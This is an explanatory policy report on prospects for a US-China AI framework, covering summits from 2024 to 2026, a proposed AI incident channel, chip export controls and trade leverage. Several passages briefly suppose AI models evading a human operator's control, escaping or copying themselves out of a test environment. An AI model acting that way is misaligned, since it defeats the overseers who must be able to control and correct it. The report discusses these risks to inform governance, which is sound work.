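# An international AI agreement with China: its prospects and the use of trade leverage

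## What would count as an AI framework, and what is trade leverage?

An international framework on artificial intelligence (AI) is any set of rules or procedures on AI that two or more governments agree to follow. The term covers a hotline between two capitals as well as a treaty with inspectors. Governments have built many similar arrangements for nuclear weapons, shipping and motor vehicles, but few for AI. Whether they build more depends largely on the United States and China, which make the most advanced AI systems. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the two countries as rivals that each see AI as critical to their competition.

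The United States and China are also large trading partners. Since early 2025 they have raised tariffs on each other's goods and restricted each other's access to technologies and materials, then suspended some of both under a truce. Trade leverage is the ability to change another government's choices by granting or withholding access to trade and technology, or by threatening to withhold it. The United States has leverage because China wants advanced chips and American customers, and China has leverage because it dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. People who want China in an AI framework but doubt that it would join unprompted are likely to ask whether trade leverage could help.

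### Five kinds of framework

The least demanding kind of framework is a schedule of regular talks. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, hosted by each side in turn, with an agenda both must accept. The details stay confidential, either side may leave on three months' notice, and neither promises to change how it sails or flies. Such talks are easy to start and easy to drop. VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reports that the maritime meetings stopped after December 2021 and later restarted in Honolulu. The talks have still outlasted several crises, and The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* records that officers from both sides met again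 in Hawaii in May 2026.

An incident channel lets governments warn each other quickly when something goes wrong. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the line carried text rather than speech so that leaders would have time to read carefully before they replied. During the Six-Day War of 1967, the two governments used it almost two dozen times, in part to explain American fleet movements that Moscow could have taken as hostile. President Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward".

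The hotline left each leader free to stay silent. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is stricter, requiring a state that has such an accident to "forthwith notify" the countries it may affect (United Nations, 1986). The convention has 136 parties, and the duty is triggered by an accident that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). An AI channel with a duty to report would also need a trigger, but it would be harder to write. Instruments can detect radiation abroad, while a stolen model or an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control may leave no trace that another country can see.

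In a political statement, governments publicly declare a shared position without taking on a legal obligation. One example is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which Washington and Beijing set out the terms on which they would deal with each other. Two more joint communiqués followed by 1982. A government that breaks such a statement mainly damages its own reputation, but the statements can last. The maritime agreement that the defence ministries drew up in 1998 invoked the principles of all three communiqués in its opening lines. A small example already exists for AI. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the autumn 2026 summits, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

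Shared testing standards are more demanding, because they affect how companies work. Motor vehicle regulation offers a precedent that includes both China and the United States. Under the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the establishing of global technical regulations for wheeled vehicles* (1998), governments write common technical rules for cars and parts. No member has to adopt them, and a member's own rules may be stricter or looser. The agreement could not take effect until at least five parties had joined, including the European Community, Japan and the United States, presumably because a common standard without the main carmaking economies would have had little value. China has been a party since December 2000, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

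The AI counterpart would be a common set of evaluations, meaning systematic tests of what a model can do and what harm it could cause. Sheehan proposes that the two countries share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control. But knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it, so Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share whatever helps safety far more than it helps capability. By that rule, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Exchanging test methods is a smaller step than adopting a common standard, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has so far spoken only of the exchange, in the speech that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers.

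The most demanding kind of framework is a binding agreement with verification. "Binding" means that the commitment creates legal obligations. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping them; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that this is typically done by detecting violations. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted this unprecedented intrusion because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster. However, the treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, and the United States and China are both recognised nuclear powers under it. A verified AI agreement would therefore require both governments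 to accept checks that this treaty does not require of them.

Each of the five kinds requires governments to give up more than the one before, but an agreement can be legally binding and still require little. The nuclear accident convention, for example, is a binding treaty that requires little more than a prompt warning. Governments don't have to take the steps in order, although some planners would like them to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lays out a path that starts with voluntary transparency, moves to limits that the two powers first test between themselves, and ends with a formal treaty. Sheehan, however, thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now.

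### Three subjects for rules

Each of these kinds could apply to different uses of AI, and a government may accept rules for one use while refusing them for another.

Military use is the first AI issue on which the two presidents have agreed. Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His claim is plausible, because neither side has to give up a product or slow a company down, and each has reason to fear that the other's software could start a war by mistake. But the promise would be very hard to check, because it concerns decisions made inside command posts.

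Both governments regard non-state actors that could misuse AI, such as terrorists and criminal groups, as threats. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after the May 2026 summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such groups from obtaining powerful models. This shared interest conflicts with the commercial practice of releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and a company cannot recall them once they are published. A strict rule on misuse could therefore restrict what AI companies may publish, which is a larger concession than a promise to oppose terrorism.

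The third subject, the development of frontier models, is central to the rivalry. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Rules might require tests before release or limit how powerful a system anyone may train. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that when Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system in September 2026, Trump also expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

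Such rules also need a definition that officials can apply. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed meaning of "frontier AI". Some definitions are based on what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses one of these and sets no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology does. Others are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but may miss a smaller model that better methods have made just as capable. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to spend the first round of official talks in 2026 on basic terms like these, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

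### Tariffs, controls, threats and offers

A tariff is a tax on imports. It makes foreign goods more expensive, so exporters lose sales, while importers and their customers at home bear part of the cost. An export control requires companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. Governments long used these controls mainly to keep weapons and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, from strategic competitors.

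Blacklists target named companies rather than types of goods. Suppliers generally need a licence to sell controlled American technology to a company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. China has its own version, the unreliable entity list, and added 28 American companies to it in January 2025, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*.

A government can use any of these tools to make a threat or an offer. A threat leaves the other side worse off if it refuses, as when Trump announced in October 2025 a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods from the following month, in response to new Chinese controls on rare earths. An offer makes the other side better off if it accepts and leaves its position unchanged if it refuses. An example would be a licence for a chip that Washington had previously withheld. A government does not have to carry out a threat that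 works, but if the threat fails, it must either back down or hurt its own importers and exporters. When an offer is accepted, the government always has to give up something to fulfil it.

All this depends on the starting point used for comparison, and negotiators disagree about that. According to Just Security, the United States put new export controls on chip-design software and ethane shortly before a round of trade talks in June 2025. Ethane is a gas used in petrochemical plants and has no close link to weapons. China then pledged more regular exports of critical minerals, and Washington withdrew the new controls. An American negotiator could call the withdrawal a concession, and a Chinese negotiator could reply that it only restored the position of a few weeks before. Just Security distinguishes controls that are central to long-term security from those imposed to be bargained away, and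 warns that mixing the two makes security look negotiable.

Making a concession on one subject conditional on a concession on another is called issue linkage. A simple case would run like this:

> Washington agrees to license a more powerful chip for sale to China.
> In return, Beijing requires Chinese developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

Linkage appeals to a government that has little to offer on the subject it cares about but plenty to offer on others. It also makes each deal depend on the other, so a dispute over chips could end the testing. Sheehan also objects to this exchange, arguing that making AI safe takes sustained effort by people who want to succeed, and that a government doing it as a favour will do it half-heartedly. This objection is strongest for research and testing, where outsiders can hardly measure effort, and weaker for commitments they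 can observe, such as a limit on the size of a data centre.

A concession that follows a threat or an offer does not prove leverage, since the other government may have wanted to make it anyway. The two sides may even disagree about whether an exchange took place. When the US government announced in the summer of 2025 that Nvidia could again sell its H20 chip in China, some observers thought this was in exchange for Chinese minerals, but Chinese officials said the Americans had decided on their own.

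### Why chips connect the two policies

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Many are graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images but which also suit the many parallel calculations that AI requires. Compute is the total processing power available for training and running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly to include the software and data centres that make the chips usable. A common measure of the compute used to train a model is the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

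Trade policy and AI policy overlap on chips, which are both an export good and a main physical input to frontier models. Officials can count chips in factories, at customs posts and in data centres, whereas algorithms and model parameters can cross a border as files. Export controls on chips therefore already limit AI, but one government imposes them on another without its consent. A negotiated agreement could also limit AI through chips. Finke models an agreement that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model and raises the cap once the parties judge it safe. To enforce it, governments would need to know who holds how many chips, which is much of what export-control officials try to find out now.

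The connection has limits. A company can rent computing power in another country without importing chips, which is why the Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict the chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers, as AsiaOne reports. Finke points out that even a low cap on compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Chip controls also cannot target just one of the three subjects. China has deliberately broken down the barriers between its civilian and military technology sectors, so American controls aimed at military modernisation also hold back civilian development, as Just Security notes. So even when Washington describes a measure as military, Beijing can see it as an attack on China's whole AI industry.

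Can governments secure an AI framework that includes China, and if so, what kind, and on what subject? Can tariffs, export controls or the promise to lift them help secure it, or do they make the two powers less willing to agree?

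## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Since May 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a direct line for AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American side says they have also agreed that humans must take part in other major military decisions. None of these commitments is legally binding. Every result so far belongs to the three least demanding kinds of framework, and neither government has announced negotiations on shared testing standards or a binding agreement.

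| Date and place | Result | Kind of framework | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | One round of official talks | Talks | No further AI talks until September 2026 |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political statement | Still stands, with no means of checking it |
| May 2026, Beijing | Plan for a government dialogue on AI | Talks | Led to AI talks in September |
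| September 2026, Washington | Super intelligence dialogue and a line for incidents | Talks and incident channel | No session announced under the new name; no sign that the line is open |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military actions | Political statement at most | Reported by Washington, absent from Beijing's account |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team was led by diplomats from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not by the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance, though the science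 ministry, the internet regulator and others supported them. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks.

At the first meeting of the AI talks, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials brought up trade measures, objecting to American restrictions on their AI sector, including export controls on AI chips.

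The talks produced no joint statement or joint project. In separate accounts, the Americans called them "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides said they wanted to continue, but more than two years passed before officials held another round.

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the White House announced that both sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions" on using nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had ruled out leaving a nuclear strike to a machine. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the AI Safety China newsletter, credits the statement to the Geneva talks six months earlier, which had seemed to achieve nothing.

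The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software that might analyse radar data or recommend a response beforehand. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of several Chinese experts whose views AI Safety China collected, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. Sun would rather build on the Lima wording by setting more detailed red lines between the two countries and bringing in other nuclear powers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Neither government has announced progress on either step.

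After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington showed little interest in reviving the AI safety talks. According to Geopolitechs, AI negotiations between the two countries were mostly about chip exports and compute.

### The three summits of 2026

A new model seems to have helped restart the talks. In spring 2026, the American developer Anthropic gave only limited access to a model called Mythos. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, say they believe this changed how the Trump administration approached the risks of frontier models. They report that it also worried the administration's Chinese counterparts.

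Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, but did not give its scope. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews, where they described it differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

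Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials used the meeting to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

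Security officials and diplomats handled AI at the Geneva talks in 2024. In 2026 Bessent and He are in charge of both AI and trade. This makes it easier to link the two issues and use trade as leverage, but it also raises the risk that a quarrel over tariffs interrupts the work on AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most concrete text so far. The White House published its version in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the Friday, and the Chinese version appeared the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word. The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue doesn't have to produce a result, and there is no deadline for establishing the channel.

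The two versions differ on the date and the name. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing expected it "in November 2026". The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

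Both governments also played down how far the dialogue might go. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on detail. The statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. This is separate from the AI channel, although an AI incident involving weapons might need both.

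On 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These were American expectations, and Bessent did not announce that Beijing had agreed to them.

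Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. The first rule would cover a ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, but the second probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since a person who only watches a screen could count as involved. The agreement would still go beyond Lima, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

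China's official account does not include such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two leaders did not settle this, and Xi's statement does not mention armed forces. The longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. It uses that American term only in Trump's remarks and uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's.

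Until Beijing confirms the understanding Bessent described, or the two governments publish a text, it is an oral understanding that only one side has reported. His account may well be fair. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Xi had also called for human control of AI in September, and he could easily have agreed when the subject turned to weapons. Chinese officials may also have thought the point too close to the Lima statement to need announcing. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability", which would be an obvious place to record the understanding.

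Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, but the three leaders' joint declaration does not mention AI. The Chinese and US governments both published it, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) and the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, limits on international courts and the prevention of nuclear war. On the last point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not add a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, which would have brought Russia into the Lima commitment, as Sun had proposed. Such a sentence would have carried little force anyway, because Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according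 to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

### Has the dialogue met, and is the channel open?

China's commerce ministry called the September exchange in New York the first dialogue on AI, according to a state television headline accompanying Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Since the Geneva talks came earlier, the ministry presumably meant the first under the current arrangement. Both governments then wrote of the "next" exchange, which also implies that one had already taken place.

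A session of the dialogue is due in November. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said soon after the Washington summit that Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no date and referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her reply suggests that the foreign ministry, which led for China in Geneva, no longer does.

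Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China, but he did not describe a meeting. Two weeks later, a photo caption in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave the next round as due in November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by early December neither government appears to have announced a working session of the kind both had promised. No such session is on the public record, though officials may have met without publicity.

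A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, that time had been very short in September, so the two governments had left the specific issues for a session in November. These included how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly to report them. If that session was delayed, so was most of the work needed to make the channel usable.

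Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. Since then, neither seems to have announced that it is open, named the office that will run it or reported a test. For now, the agreement to have a channel is closer to a political statement than to a working hotline.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. The summit looks unpromising for new rules on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had stripped the summit's agenda of much of its substance, and Stan notes that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. AsiaOne expects the two presidents to finish work on tariff cuts there. They could still confirm the Shenzhen understanding in writing or open the channel, since neither step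 requires the other members' consent.

### How an incident channel would work

Washington and Beijing already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Karson and Koh explain why neither would work well for AI. A call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice, and the people at either end lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. China has also tended not to answer when relations are bad. It did not take American calls on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

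If criminals stole the parameters of a powerful American model and used it to attack power grids in several countries, the State Department would notify Beijing under one arrangement that Karson and Koh propose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already has agreements with the main American developers to test models before release, would provide technical help. China's foreign ministry would receive the notice, and specialists at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, would interpret it. The notice would follow a template agreed in advance and contain only technical facts about the incident. Officials would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

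The same channel would run in the other direction if the incident began in China. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to host both ends, because military links are especially likely to break down in a political crisis. They also want officials to exchange routine messages in quiet periods, so that both sides have used the system before the first emergency. The negotiators may choose different hosts, however, since the US Treasury has led the talks for Washington so far.

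The hardest thing to settle is what should trigger a call. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and the danger to life or property requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The American proposal in New York instead covered incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian's main example is models that escape or run out of control, and it notes that the two sides have yet to define a "major risk". The White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

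Some incidents would count under one of these definitions but not another. If a model copied itself out of a company's test environment but did no damage, the incident might count under the Chinese example. It would probably not meet Karson and Koh's threshold, and American officials might or might not see it as a threat to national security. A broad trigger gives earlier warning but also obliges each government to tell its main rival about failures inside its leading companies.

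Because reporting an AI failure is embarrassing, the two sides may disagree about whether it should be mandatory. Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, mainly because both governments could accept it quickly. Yuyuan Tantian wants deadlines, a list of information that must be shared, and consequences for a government that fails to report. Its version would resemble the nuclear accident convention more than the Cold War hotline, but it would be harder to enforce than the convention because AI failures are easier to hide than nuclear accidents. A voluntary channel needs no enforcement, but it relies on each government choosing to share bad news.

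Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting reports of AI incidents at home, so even a government willing to report incidents might learn of an escaped model late or from the press. They would start building the channel anyway, arguing that it requires little and that waiting for better domestic systems could take too long.

It may also be hard to tell what caused an incident. Karson and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a government through other mechanisms and keep this channel for shared dangers. But Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and officials may not know which they are facing in the first hours. A call would be most useful then, but the recipient would also have the most reason to doubt it. Technical details that the other side can check against its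 own network records would help more than a bare denial, which is a good reason to put engineers at both ends.

Karson and Koh also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part in the channel, as it has with earlier arrangements between the two countries. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same incidents, because neither would then hold up a channel it wanted for itself. The September summit's outcome fits that view but does not prove it. The Associated Press listed the channel and planned tariff cuts among the results, but did not report that one was traded for the other.

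## Is China the reluctant party?

Beijing has been more willing than Washington to hold official talks on AI, although the case for using trade leverage to bring China into an AI framework assumes that it would otherwise stay out. The Trump administration let the Geneva dialogue lapse in 2025. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", though he argues in the rest of the essay that it wants the talks for the wrong reasons. A government that wants talks may still refuse rules, so it matters which commitments each side would accept.

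### What Beijing asks for

Xi set out China's aims most fully in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a speech called *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

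Chinese officials use "control" more broadly than Western safety researchers do. According to Arcesati, it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. CEPA, a think tank, argues that "safe and controllable" in China also means "subordinate to the state". A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would fail that test, though an American safety researcher would see nothing wrong with it. The two governments could therefore agree to the same wording on human control and mean different things by it.

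Xi also wants a larger role for developing countries. He promised them 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026) that China supports the United Nations as "the main channel" for global AI governance. China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees commercial motives too, since the new body could steer poorer countries towards Chinese AI products.

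Open technology serves the same purpose. Xi encouraged open-source AI, which in practice mostly means open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one of these, Kimi K3, to coincide with the conference. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the world's largest open model at the time, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Schaefer thinks the popularity of such models abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, and that Xi is not ready to give up that chance despite the safety concerns. This complicates Bessent's plan to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

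Xi did not mention chips in Shanghai, but he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American technology controls. At the White House in September he told Trump that the right course was "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese account quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Academics can be more direct. After the May summit, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai described chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

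### What China already requires at home

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan calls the rules it has introduced over the past four years the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register and test their models, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. The first rules were meant to protect the state's control over information online. Regulators have since used the same system to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots. They are now developing safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Sun Xiaobo said in August that China was also speeding up work on AI legislation.

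These rules are weakest on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which applications run, yet these models matter most for an ambitious international agreement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only "modest requirements" on foundation models. Lu thinks this is because Chinese officials saw the dangers of the most capable models as distant while their own companies lagged behind. As those companies approach the frontier, officials have begun to talk about safety more. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish.

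Chinese researchers also run their own safety evaluations. Chen and Gu report that the data company Dongbi Tech Data and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models to see how well the models guard against dangerous uses of scientific knowledge. The results are useful evidence about misuse, but little evidence about whether a model would try to escape its operator's control. Some of China's leading AI thinkers have also built a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even so, Sheehan considers technical research on frontier safety newer in China than in the United States.

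China has the stronger legal framework for testing AI models, while the United States has longer technical experience. Exchanging methods could help both. But Washington would gain little by making concessions in return for a promise that Chinese developers will test their models before release, unless the promise went well beyond what Chinese regulators already require.

### What Chinese specialists would accept

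Chinese academics and former officials have written about cooperation in more detail than the government has. Their views are not official policy, but AI Safety China thinks they influence the domestic debate. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Three months later the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, argued that only China and the United States could move the world towards an effective framework. That argument fits poorly with the official position that the United Nations should lead, although Beijing may see the two approaches as complementary.

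Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and looks for narrow subjects where both countries face the same danger. In May she suggested shared definitions of risks, exchanges on how to evaluate models, and exercises in which officials rehearse responding to an AI emergency. In September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she called the long gap in official talks remarkable.

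Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more ambitious. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he credits the Geneva meeting with making AI a standing item in official dialogue between the two countries. He wants to add loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes to the agenda, along with employment, climate change and public health. With a list that long, officials could fill a session with the easy subjects and leave the dangerous ones for later.

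Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most specific about what China would refuse. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) writes that China will not accept "being folded passively into" systems for risk assessment or technology review that are "defined unilaterally by the US". She would let the two countries exchange model evaluation methods, safety incident reports, and techniques for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She would also support common formats for evaluations. But she would not treat American test results as an international standard, and she rejects "intrusive audits" of a model's parameters, training data or core engineering.

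Cai distinguishes between telling the other side how to run a test and letting the other side run it. Rules written jointly by Chinese and American officials would answer her complaint about unilateral standards. They might not answer her objection to audits, since even a jointly designed audit could expose a company's secrets. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese auditors.

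### The case for doubting Beijing

Sceptics point first to the Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats objected to American export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the diplomats' motive for the talks was to get those controls lifted, and McGuire concludes that Beijing regards safety talks as a way to get technology. But Chinese officials and companies have repeatedly named American controls as the biggest constraint on their AI industry, so Chinese diplomats would naturally raise them in any meeting on AI.

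McGuire also argues that China has little incentive to limit AI capability. In the spring of 2026 McGuire put China about eight months behind the United States and thought that Beijing believed it could close the gap. A limit would make closing it harder, so McGuire expects China to reject any serious limit, or to accept one and then break it. Terrorists with a dangerous model would threaten China too, but McGuire thinks that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind. Beijing gives up little by holding talks, though, and they offer regular opportunities to ask for chips.

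McGuire adds that China is already trying to catch up illicitly, by smuggling chips and through "distillation", in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. China also has a long record of scepticism about arms control, and its leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which McGuire thinks gave American and Soviet leaders a deep sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. McGuire sees the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a sensible exception, because it did not constrain China's AI development.

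This is a serious case, but Geneva is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The Chinese diplomats had technical agencies behind them, and the Lima statement followed without any announced easing of chip controls in return. Beijing has also been slow to accept American chips when they were available. At the time of the May 2026 summit, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The centre gives more weight to the American conditions, which included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States. On either explanation, China does not seem willing to accept American chips on just any terms.

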